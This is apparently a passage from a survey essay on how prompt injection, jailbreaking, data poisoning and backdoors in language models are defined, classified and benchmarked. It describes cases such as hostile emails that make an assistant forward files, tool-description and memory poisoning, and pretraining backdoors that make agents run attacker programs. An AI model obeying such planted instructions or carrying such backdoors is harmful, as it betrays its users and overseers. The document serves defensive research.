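Sorting attacks by route is useful because it can show which defences might work. One check in Siu and colleagues' framework is whether an instruction comes from an authenticated source. This check can help catch indirect injections, but direct injections and jailbreaks both pass it because the user is authenticated. A developer choosing defences might reasonably want to group direct injections with jailbreaks and put indirect injections in a separate category.

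However, the route doesn't always identify the attacker. A user could write a harmful request in a document and upload it to a chatbot. The text arrives as outside data, but the user is the attacker and the aim is a jailbreak. An innocent user could also copy a web page into the chat without noticing the instructions in it, so that someone else's attack arrives in the user's message. Damianakis and Psounis' ranking deals with both cases by giving no authority to uploaded files or to text quoted inside a user's message.

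*Talk is (Not) Cheap* also has a second scheme, which sorts attacks by target and technique and so keeps the two properties apart, as Li and Fung recommend. A harmful request that arrives through outside data has its own cell, for bypassing safety through indirect injection. The paper treats this as a compound attack, in which the model has to accept outside text as an instruction and its safety training also has to fail.

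### Jailbreaking as a form of direct injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use crafted text to change what a trained model does, so it is easy to treat one as a type of the other. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that the widely used threat lists from OWASP and MITRE classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

Schulhoff, who led the work on HackAPrompt, used to hold a similar view. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff recalls thinking of injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case of tricking a chatbot into breaking a company's terms of service. Schulhoff found no agreed definitions while writing the HackAPrompt paper and relied on what seemed to be the consensus.

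A discussion on the social network X changed Schulhoff's mind about how to define the two terms. Goodside had presented a prompt injection that used invisible text, another user asked whether it was prompt injection, and Willison explained how injection differs from jailbreaking. Schulhoff now defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as getting past a model's safety mechanisms.

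Schulhoff's new account may separate jailbreaks and prompt injections too sharply, since two of its examples fit better with the view that the attacks overlap. It describes jailbreaks as involving no developer instructions, but one of its examples is a well-known persona prompt for ChatGPT, which has a system prompt. In its example of an injection, a visitor to a book recommendation site types an instruction to threaten a politician. A model's safety training should make it refuse that too, so the attack is also a jailbreak.

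### Two terms for the same thing

Some people use the terms interchangeably without arguing that they should be synonyms. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, suggested that the name was partly to blame, because people tend to guess what a new term means, and those who don't know about SQL injection guess that prompt injection means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. The best argument for treating the terms as synonyms is that usage determines what words mean. Willison had already conceded this in 2024 and doubted that anyone could still correct the mistake.

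Research papers also blur the boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025) lists role-play and encoded text as prompt injection methods, and its review of related work cites a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts.

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of small classifiers that screen text for safety problems. Its review of earlier work separates jailbreaks from prompt injections, which it limits to attacks placed in third-party content. But the classifiers' "jailbreak" task includes indirect prompt injection, along with stealing secrets and misusing tools. A single score for "jailbreak detection" therefore wouldn't show which of these attacks a classifier had caught, although the classifiers can also give a text several narrower labels. This may not matter to someone who wants to block every attack.

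### Five test cases

The table applies the first four views to five attacks. Damianakis and Psounis classify the first three attacks themselves, and *Talk is (Not) Cheap* has a category for extracting system prompts. Most of the other labels follow from the papers' definitions. In the fifth attack, a user gets a cooking assistant to write a football report, although its operator has told it to discuss only food.

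| Attack | Overlap | Technique and goal | Route | Form of direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request to a model with no system prompt | Jailbreak | Injection, with jailbreaking as the goal | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, and so a direct injection |
| User extracts a confidential system prompt | Injection | Injection, with prompt leaking as the goal | Information disclosure | Direct injection |
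| Shop's assistant recommends a competitor | Injection | Injection, with another goal | Jailbreak if typed, injection if planted in outside data | Direct injection if typed, indirect if planted |
| Harmful request hidden in a web page | Both | Indirect injection, with jailbreaking as the goal | Injection | Indirect injection, with no place for the jailbreak |
| User overrides the cooking assistant's rule | Injection | Injection, with another goal | Jailbreak | Direct injection |

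The disagreement is clearest in the cooking assistant example. The football report counts as a jailbreak if attacks are sorted by route, but the other three views classify it as a prompt injection and not a jailbreak.

Sorting attacks by route gives the most stable labels, because an annotator usually needs to know only where the text came from. Damianakis and Psounis could list whether the attacks were direct or indirect for each of the twenty datasets they combined. But sorting by route also puts the football report in the same category as a request for a weapon. The operator could deal with the first by limiting what the application does, whereas answering the second is a failure of the model's safety training.

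Under Li and Fung's definitions, the technique is also easy to label, but all five attacks are injections, so only the goal distinguishes them. The goal is harder to judge, because whether a request counts as a jailbreak depends on what the model's developers trained it to refuse, which varies between models and can change with retraining. Li and Fung also name only two goals, so the competitor and football cases have no specific label unless the scheme adds more.

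The overlap view separates the cases best, but it depends on facts that an annotator often can't see. Suppose a dataset contains only a user's request for a football report. The request was an injection if the system prompt limited the assistant to cooking and an ordinary request otherwise, but the annotator doesn't have the system prompt to check.

Siu and colleagues show that the same problem affects indirect injection. An agent may receive an instruction to delete a file, and the wording can be identical whether the user is tidying up or an attacker is destroying data. They therefore define an indirect injection by two conditions, which must both hold:

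- At least one source of the instruction is not authenticated: s ∉ S_auth.
- The resulting action does not serve the user's task: Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0.

Here s is the source, S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, aₜ is the action, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier steps, and o₀ is the user's objective. The function Hₐ equals 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't. If a user asks an agent to follow an online recipe, an instruction to bake at 350°F meets only the first condition, so it is legitimate. An email that gets the agent to send out customer data when the user wanted a summary meets both. Siu and colleagues call Hₐ an "oracle function" because it describes the result a perfect check would give. Real systems can only approximate it, so some labels would still depend on judgement even with a complete log.

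Treating jailbreaking as a form of direct injection fails when the harmful request is hidden in a web page. The model's safety training fails just as it would if the user had typed the request, but the injection is indirect. Dropping the word "direct" fixes this case, but the definition still doesn't fit a jailbreak of a model that has no system prompt. Calling that jailbreak an injection suggests that the model followed the wrong instructions, when it had no others to follow. A researcher who counted injections to measure how well models separate instructions from data would then include failures that have nothing to do with that ability.

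## When is poisoning a backdoor, and when is it an injection?

Poisoning is a method and a backdoor is a result, so poisoned training data produces a backdoor only if the model learns to respond to a trigger. Poisoned data that a model reads after training, such as a web page or a note in an agent's memory, is an injection if it contains instructions that the model follows. Some poisoning is neither, such as a false statement in a database that misleads the model but contains no instruction and creates no hidden behaviour.

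Published attacks often have names that don't follow these distinctions, so a developer who relies on an attack's name may choose a defence that can't work.

### Poisoning without a backdoor, and backdoors without poisoning

Biggio and colleagues' attack on a digit classifier raised its error rate without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage of this kind in language models. They trained poisoned models and matching clean ones, then compared them on clean text:

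Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and P is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. The damage Δ grew roughly as εᵃ. If the training loss depended smoothly on ε, the exponent a would normally be 2, because a little poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that shift. In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and it varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. This measure does not involve triggers, so it would miss a backdoor that left performance on clean text intact.

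BadEdit creates a backdoor by editing the model's weights, so a search of the training data would not reveal it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites BadEdit alongside PoisonedRAG, which does not change the weights.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text, usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text. Under that assumption, attacking a larger model would take more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

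"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and, in the main runs, about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

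The researchers compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

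Smaller experiments with other backdoors gave similar results. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, not writing enough of it.

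Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

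With the file path as the trigger, the largest agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of outputs contained the command. Documents that stated the trigger's effect as a fact worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. The conversations reached 3.2% with the file path.

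These results don't show that 250 documents could plant such a backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of the data meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. In the single training run with 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. All three model sizes also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

The rare string reaches the agent by the same route as an indirect injection, and Hu and colleagues say this part of their test simulates one. But the string is not an instruction, and models trained without the poison never produced the command. Deleting the string from a web page would prevent one use of the backdoor but would not remove it from the model.

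### Attacks whose names can mislead

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, designed the attack in their title to make a model behave as if someone had added an instruction to certain prompts:

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x ∈ Xₜ
M(x) = response to x, otherwise

M is the model, x is the user's prompt, p is the attacker's "virtual prompt", and ⊕ joins the two prompts. Xₜ is the set of prompts that activate the backdoor, such as all those about OpenAI. The researchers generated prompts on the topic, had another model answer them with p attached, then removed p and added the prompts and answers to the training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%. Adding p openly to an unpoisoned model's prompts raised them to only 21%.

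Yan and colleagues use both "backdooring" and "injection" in their paper's title, but say in a footnote that the attack is strictly a "targeted poisoning" attack. They explain that its trigger is the subject of the prompt, whereas most backdoor triggers have little to do with the prompt's meaning. They compare it with AutoPoison, whose hidden instruction is meant to affect every answer. AutoPoison therefore has no trigger, which makes it poisoning without a backdoor.

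A jailbreak can begin in the training data too. Many developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict their preferences, and use its scores to train a chatbot. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which one of these people adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. Anyone who knows the word can later add it to a request to get past the chatbot's safety training, but the word has no effect on a chatbot without the backdoor.

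Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Corrupting the chatbot itself took about 5%, which the researchers thought might be impractical. They also suggested that the percentage of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, because training twice on data with 3% poison worked less well than training once on data with 5%. This suggestion seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, but the test was weak because the second pass repeated the same examples and the researchers didn't vary the amount of clean data separately.

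The PoisonedRAG attack plants passages in the database a model retrieves from and leaves its training data unchanged. Zou, Geng and colleagues, who introduced the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), call it "knowledge corruption" and contrast it with data poisoning. In one test, adding five passages per question to a database of about 2.7 million texts produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a version that needs only one passage per question.

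Zou and colleagues also distinguish their attack from prompt injection, which relies on instructions. Other papers group the two together. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) classifies some prompt injections as "targeted poisoning", and *RevPRAG* (2024) discusses corrupted retrieval and cites Greshake and colleagues' paper on indirect injection there.

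"Memory poisoning" can refer to at least two attacks. One is AgentPoison, whose planted examples work like a backdoor without changing the model's weights. In the other, an agent saves an attacker's instruction and follows it in a later session. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of indirect injections, classifies this as an injection that modifies the agent and gives an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as one example. It warns that restricting untrusted sources is not enough to prevent the attack, because the agent may later treat the saved instruction as trusted guidance.

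In tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in the description that a model reads to learn how to use a tool. Damianakis and Psounis discuss this attack in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and regard it as a new route for familiar injections. In their ranking, a developer's own tool descriptions have high authority, but descriptions that arrive through the protocol have none. An application that treated both alike would give an attacker's text the same authority as the developer's.

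### What backdoor benchmarks count as a backdoor

The same confusion affects benchmarks. Li and Fung's survey lists BackdoorLLM, which tests eight attack methods on eight open models, among training-time attacks. PoisonBench has "data poisoning" in its full title, but Souly and colleagues describe it as a framework for testing backdoor attacks on preference training. Rando and Tramèr released a set of poisoned models as a benchmark for jailbreak backdoors.

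The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues covers 13 attacks on retrieval systems. Three of them, including AgentPoison, have triggers, but the benchmark lists these under denial of service because the attacker's aim in its tests is to make the system refuse to answer. Someone looking for results on backdoors could easily miss these three.

Benchmarks also differ in what they require of a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' definition requires the model to behave normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues checked this in their language-switching and fine-tuning tests, and tried phrases that resemble the trigger. Yan and colleagues ran a similar check on a backdoor that added a line to Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python questions and 3% of answers to Java questions.

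Zhang, Xin and colleagues say their triggered attacks affect only questions that contain the trigger, but their formula for the attacker's objective counts only refusals of those questions. A system that refused every question would therefore get a perfect score, even though it would have no backdoor by Gu and colleagues' definition.

It is also unclear what counts as a trigger. A PoisonedRAG passage takes effect only when someone asks a targeted question, much as virtual prompt injection takes effect only when someone raises a targeted topic. Zhang, Xin and colleagues separate attacks on particular questions from attacks on any question that contains a chosen phrase. The table below follows that distinction.

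### Which remedy fits which attack

| Attack | Published as | What the attacker alters, and when | Do the weights change? | Is there a trigger? | What removes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Backdoor | The weights, before use | Yes | Yes | A clean copy of the model |
| Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack | Poisoning, backdoor | Documents, in pretraining | Yes | A phrase | Filtering the data and retraining |
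| Virtual prompt injection | Injection, backdoor | Examples, in fine-tuning | Yes | A topic | Filtering the examples and retraining |
| Rando and Tramèr's attack | Jailbreak backdoor | Preference labels, in fine-tuning | Yes | A secret word | Correcting the labels and retraining |
| PoisonedRAG | Knowledge corruption | A database, during use | No | No, a target question | Deleting the passages |
| AgentPoison | Poisoning of memory or knowledge bases | Stored examples, during use | No | Yes | Deleting the examples |
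| Instruction saved by an agent | Memory poisoning | The agent's memory, during use | No | Sometimes | Deleting the note and controlling what the agent saves |
| Malicious tool description | Tool poisoning | The description, before or during use | No | Not needed | Removing the tool, or not obeying its description |

Most of these remedies are inferred from how the attacks work, but Yan and colleagues tested theirs. They used ChatGPT to remove low-quality training examples. This caught most of the poisoned ones, because their answers no longer matched their prompts once the virtual prompt was gone. In several tests, the filtering brought the model's behaviour close to a clean model's. Asking the poisoned model at run time to be accurate and unbiased barely changed its negative or positive slant.

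A developer who took "virtual prompt injection" literally might install a detector for instructions hidden in prompts. The detector would find nothing, because the user's prompt contains no attack. Separating instructions from data more strictly wouldn't help either, since the model learned the behaviour in training.

The word "poisoned" in PoisonedRAG could lead readers to make the opposite mistake and treat the attack as training-data poisoning. If the developer retrained the model on clean data, the system would still retrieve the false passage. Deleting the passage should fix the problem from the next question on, without retraining. Separating instructions from data would do little here, because a model that never followed instructions in a document could still repeat its false claims.

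Retrieval also allows a defence with no direct equivalent for the other attacks, which is to add more texts with correct answers to the database. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues did this with one database, the success rate of the basic version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%. The false passage is still there, but the model has more evidence against it.

Separating instructions from data fits tool poisoning best, but the model can't simply ignore a tool's description, because it needs the description to use the tool. For instance, it has to use the information that the tool converts currencies without following an added order to send the user's files somewhere.

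A filter that looks for known jailbreaks is unlikely to help against Rando and Tramèr's attack, because the secret word can be almost anything. A single dollar sign was enough to corrupt their reward model.

### Should "poisoning" cover all of these attacks?

Using "poisoning" broadly still makes sense because in all these attacks, someone corrupts stored material that a system relies on, and the harm comes later, often to a user who has done nothing unusual. The attacker may not know which attack they are carrying out. Souly et al. and Zou et al. both cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with about 6.5% of Wikipedia. A single false edit could enter one company's training data and another company's retrieval database. Checking where data come from and who can change them would protect both companies.

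But this definition also covers much of what authors usually call prompt injection. An email in an inbox is stored data, so if an assistant followed a hidden instruction in it, that would count as poisoning. BadEdit would count too, because a file of weights is stored material that a system trusts. The term "poisoning" would then no longer distinguish corrupted data from a corrupted model.

"Trust" can also mean either relying on a text's information or following its instructions. Damianakis and Psounis' ranking gives retrieved documents and automatically saved memories no authority to instruct the model, but retrieving them is pointless unless the system trusts their information to some extent. PoisonedRAG exploits trust in information, while tool poisoning exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions in text that should have no authority.

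The broad meaning is therefore more useful for preventing attacks than for repairing the damage. A developer would know what to clean if the term named the corrupted material, as in "training-data poisoning" or "retrieval poisoning". They still wouldn't know whether the attack was an injection, because a poisoned database entry could contain either a false date or an instruction to forward the user's emails.

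## Why do taxonomies of the same attacks disagree?

Taxonomies disagree mostly because they sort attacks by different properties, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Two taxonomies can therefore label the same attack differently and both be right. The disagreement does more harm when a taxonomy mixes several properties in one list, or when two taxonomies use the same name for different attacks.

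### One attack, seven labels

Suppose an attacker emails someone whose AI assistant reads their inbox. The attacker poses as the company's IT department and asks the assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The table gives this attack's label on each of seven axes.

| Axis | Label for the email attack |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Theft of information |
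| Route of entry | Indirect injection, by email |
| Wording | A false claim of authority |
| Stage of the attack | Entry when the assistant reads the email, theft when it forwards the files |
| Attacker's access | Can send email, but can't see the model's weights or system prompt |
| Trust boundary crossed | The assistant treats outside data as an instruction |
| How the attacker found the text | Wrote it by hand |

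Many of these labels can change independently. If a program had produced the same email by trial and error, only the last label would change. Others tend to change together, so if the user had typed the request, the attack would be a direct injection and would no longer cross the boundary between outside data and instructions.

Even a single axis can be ambiguous. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what an attacker intends from what happens. For example, an attack meant to reveal a system prompt might make the model stop answering. A taxonomy would class this attack as a leak if it sorts by intent, but as a loss of service if it sorts by outcome.

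A taxonomy with one well-defined axis could still give the email a clear label, but a list containing "data theft", "indirect injection" and "social engineering" could not, because the email fits all three. If annotators had to choose one, two careful annotators could choose differently without either making a mistake, and the category totals would depend partly on the annotators' habits. Liao and colleagues' four categories have this problem.

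### What 44 schemes sort by

Damianakis and Psounis collected 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for prompt injections and jailbreaks, and compared their categories with a scheme of their own. Its only axis is construction, meaning how the attacker builds the text. To find the classes, they held the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the text could change to make a model comply. They settled on six, which the email attack can illustrate:

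- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself, for instance by telling the assistant to drop its earlier task.
- **Structural spoofing** changes the apparent source, by formatting the text to look like a system message.
- **Obfuscation** makes the text harder to inspect, for instance by putting it in code or another language.
- **Social engineering** adds a reason to comply, such as the claim to be from the IT department.
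- **Scenario framing** changes the situation, perhaps by telling the assistant that it is in a test or a story.
- **Output coercion** restricts the response, for instance by forbidding the assistant to refuse or to ask for confirmation.

An attack can belong to several classes because the labels apply to pieces of its text. For example, if an email claims authority in ordinary sentences and also uses a fake system tag, the sentences are social engineering and the tag is structural spoofing.

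Damianakis and Psounis's scheme leaves out the attacker's goal, the delivery and how the attacker found the attack text. For example, in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, a detector missed the instructions in an email because they seemed to address its human reader. Damianakis and Psounis label this as instruction manipulation, with some social engineering. The stolen data left through an image in Copilot's reply, which they count as delivery, so their classes don't describe how the data got out.

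The 44 schemes have 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 fit at least one of the six classes, though some of them also depend on another axis. The other 709 are on other axes. Schemes with more categories contribute more to these totals. HackAPrompt has 29 techniques, while Open-Prompt-Injection, a formal scheme, has five. The totals therefore describe the pooled categories rather than a typical taxonomy.

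Some schemes come from official or industry bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and OWASP, and others come from research papers. Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* (2023) starts from the reasons safety training fails, and Zeng and colleagues (2024) list 40 persuasion techniques from social science. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) ranks messages by the authority of their source, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into seven stages. The table gives the axes that Damianakis and Psounis identified in eight schemes and applies each to the email.

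| Scheme | What it sorts by | What it would record about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Threat and method of injection | Information gathering, through content the assistant reads |
| Wei and colleagues | Why safety training failed | Nothing, unless developers trained the model to refuse such requests |
| Rao and colleagues | Linguistic level of the technique, and intent | Persuasion, and information leakage |
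| Zeng and colleagues | Persuasion technique | A false identity |
| *The Instruction Hierarchy* | Authority of the source, and goal | A source with little authority overriding the user |
| NIST | Attacker's objective and capability | Theft of data by someone who can alter what the assistant reads |
| *The Promptware Kill Chain* | Stage of the attack | How far the attack has got |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Delivery, propagation and encoding | An indirect injection that does not spread and is not encoded |

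Schemes that use the same axis can still divide it differently. Rao and colleagues also sort by how the attacker builds the text, but they use levels of language, from spelling up to meaning in context. Their highest level, pragmatics, includes role-play, persuasion and repeated requests, which Damianakis and Psounis spread over four classes. Rao and colleagues class the character strings that GCG finds as a "lexical" technique, while Damianakis and Psounis class them as obfuscation.

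Some kinds of attack also have no name in most schemes. Structural spoofing is a category in only eight of the 29 schemes in the main comparison. MITRE's list includes it, but NIST's and OWASP's do not.

### Are the other taxonomies really mixed?

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that most earlier taxonomies either sort attacks by something other than construction or mix several axes. This result depends partly on their choice of construction as the main axis. Their comparison uses a dot to mark each "other" axis that a scheme mixes in, but sometimes a dot means only that the scheme sorts by something other than construction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* has a dot for the stage of the attack, although stage is its main axis, and *The Instruction Hierarchy* has one for trust. A comparison built around stages would have treated the six construction classes as sorting by a different axis.

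The dots also don't distinguish a muddled list from a scheme that records several properties separately. Rao and colleagues call technique and intent "orthogonal dimensions" and have a separate set of categories for each, so an annotator can record both. Their scheme still gets a dot for goal, and it isn't marked in the column for schemes that use separate facets.

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks into 14 kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing and malware, and criticize earlier taxonomies for sorting by a prompt's form or the method that generated it instead of by the attacker's intent. Damianakis and Psounis exclude intent because an attacker can change the topic and keep the same construction. Greshake and colleagues had earlier sorted by threat, which they considered more stable than technique. All three choices are reasonable, and none of these arguments shows that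 the other ways of sorting are wrong.

Researchers disagree about what a given scheme sorts by. Rao and colleagues describe Wei and colleagues' scheme as a classification of techniques, whereas Damianakis and Psounis say that it sorts by failure mode. *Jailbroken*, the paper by Wei and colleagues, gives two explanations for why safety training fails and also lists 30 attack methods, so the two descriptions may draw on different parts of it. Rao and colleagues also say that Greshake and colleagues' taxonomy contains no techniques, while Damianakis and Psounis list the injection method as one of its axes.

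The crosswalk still shows that researchers can't simply match the categories of one scheme to those of another. It gives weaker support to the claim that six classes are enough. Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class, but they could assign any category that didn't fit to another axis. For example, some attackers start with small requests and work up to a forbidden one. The scheme labels each message separately and treats the sequence as delivery. Someone who thought the build-up itself made the model comply might want a class for it. Damianakis and Psounis describe the crosswalk as evidence, not proof.

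### Many names for one attack, and one name for many

Different names can hide that two papers are about the same attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers on language model security. Merging duplicates reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups. GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreak prompts automatically, appeared under 11 names in 259.

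The drop from 6,366 to 2,521 comes partly from papers mentioning the same attack under the same name, so it does not measure how many names were redundant. GCG and AutoDAN alone account for at least 635 mentions. The 29 names are better evidence of confusion, although some may differ only slightly, such as an abbreviation written out in full. An automated count might still treat them as 29 different attacks.

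Merging names can create new errors. The researchers sorted more than 50 sets of variant names by hand and added rules against merging a single attack, such as GCG, into a family, such as "gradient-based" attacks. They also had to keep apart different attacks that share a name. For example, Damianakis and Psounis cite AutoDAN as a genetic method, which repeatedly varies and selects prompts, but Hossain and colleagues describe a gradient-based method of the same name by other researchers.

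Even the most specific categories in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* can be very broad. Sixty of them each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images that mislead a model, contains 126. Counting categories would therefore understate the variety of attacks on images, though GCG attacks would seem more varied than they are if we counted names instead.

Two papers used nearly identical names for different attacks. Rao and colleagues used "direct instruction" for telling a model to ignore its earlier prompt and do something else. The paper that introduced HouYi used "direct injection" for adding another command to the existing task. In an application that summarizes news articles, the first attack would replace the summary, while the second could leave it in place and add a rude remark. A filter that looks for orders to ignore earlier instructions might catch only the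 first. Schulhoff and colleagues noticed the similar names while compiling HackAPrompt's list and replaced them with "context ignoring" and "context continuation", which make the difference clear.

Taxonomies can disagree because they use the same term for different attacks. Rao and colleagues use "denial of service" for attacks that make a model output little or no text. Schulhoff and colleagues use it for attempts to stop other people using a service, for instance by making the model write extremely long answers. A monitor that flagged unusually short answers would catch the first kind of attack and miss the second.

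The term "token smuggling" is just as unreliable. Schulhoff and colleagues use it as another name for payload splitting, in which the attacker divides a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. The CyberSecEval benchmark lists the two separately, and Damianakis and Psounis classify its version of token smuggling as encoded text. A researcher who pooled results labelled "token smuggling" from Schulhoff and colleagues and CyberSecEval would combine attacks that may need different defences.

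### When a method and its product count as two attacks

A paper might describe a single experiment both as using GCG and as testing adversarial suffixes, the strings that GCG finds. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* records GCG and adversarial suffixes as two attack groups, one for the method and one for the text it produces.

The paper presents this as a way to prevent double-counting. It does distinguish methods of finding attacks from the attacks they produce, but the total of 2,521 includes both. Of the 2,360 groups placed in the taxonomy, 492 (21%) are methods, and they account for about 40% of the mentions in its categories. Quoting 2,521 as the number of ways to attack a model would therefore count these methods as attacks.

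The paper's second scheme, a grid of targets and techniques, classifies each method by the text it produces. It therefore puts GCG under obfuscation, where GCG's suffixes could also appear.

Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by labelling only the text, so two identical strings get the same labels whether a person or a program wrote them. But a defender may also need to know where a string came from, because blocking one string does little against a program that can find another.

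The count also depends on what makes two attacks different. Damianakis and Psounis' collection includes 2,000 attack templates from the benchmark Agent Security Bench. These templates combine 400 requests with five ways of wording them, so one could reasonably count them as five, 400 or 2,000 attacks.

### Which disagreements do harm?

People who use taxonomies for different purposes need different categories. A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, needs to know what kinds of text to try next, so it is useful to sort attacks by how they are written. A standards body writes for many organizations with different systems. It may prefer to sort by what attackers want and what they can reach, because those categories remain useful when the wording of attacks changes. A benchmark author needs categories whose results a judge can check. The judge needs a record of an assistant's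 actions to check whether it forwarded a file, but only its reply to check whether it wrote an insult.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* uses two schemes for different purposes. Its taxonomy follows the way researchers study and publish attacks, which helps readers find papers. Its grid sorts attacks by the attacker's target and the defence the attack gets around, which helps with checking benchmarks. The same attack can therefore count as jailbreaking in the taxonomy and as service disruption in the grid without contradiction.

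Sorting attacks along different axes does little harm if each scheme states its axis and the original attack is available. Anyone with the full email attack could label it by goal for one scheme and by wording for another. If the record says only "data theft", readers can't tell how the attack reached the model. Differences in meaning are worse because the same label covers different attacks, so a table that combined both kinds of "denial of service" would look consistent.

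A clear purpose also doesn't prevent categories from overlapping. In the grid, the email attack could count as "information exfiltration", because files leave the company, or as "system and tool hijacking", because the assistant takes an action. The cell for information exfiltration through indirect injection contains no categories, and the paper describes this as a gap in the literature it covers. Yet EchoLeak was such an attack, and the paper assigns two benchmarks to that cell. The missing attacks are probably under system and tool hijacking, which has 45 categories for indirect injection. A reader who saw only the empty cell might conclude that nobody had studied data theft by email.

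## Do the mismatches change what benchmarks test?

Mismatched definitions change how wide a range of attacks a benchmark appears to test. One benchmark covers six classes of attack if all its attacks count as prompt injections, but only one class if most of them count as jailbreaks. There is much less evidence that the mismatches change what designers put into benchmarks. Many benchmarks test a narrow range of attacks, but cost, scoring problems and the reuse of old attacks explain many of the gaps at least as well as the mismatches do. No study has isolated the effect of taxonomies.

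### Three audits of coverage

In 2026, three groups of researchers each checked existing benchmarks against a taxonomy of their own.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* checked benchmarks against its grid, which has four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the defence the attack gets around. Obfuscation, for instance, gets around input filters. The researchers read each benchmark's documentation, matched its attack methods to their most specific categories, and looked up which cells those categories belonged to. A cell counted as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark had one to four methods for it.

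They focused on three benchmarks. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours and 18 methods for getting a model to produce them. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which an agent reads planted instructions while using its tools. AgentDojo has 629 test cases in which an agent does tasks in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank, and some of what it reads contains planted instructions. The table shows how many of the most specific categories fall in each cell and which benchmarks test that cell.

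| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | 78 (HarmBench, partly) | 108 (HarmBench) | 125 (HarmBench) | 53 (HarmBench, partly) | 0 | 13 |
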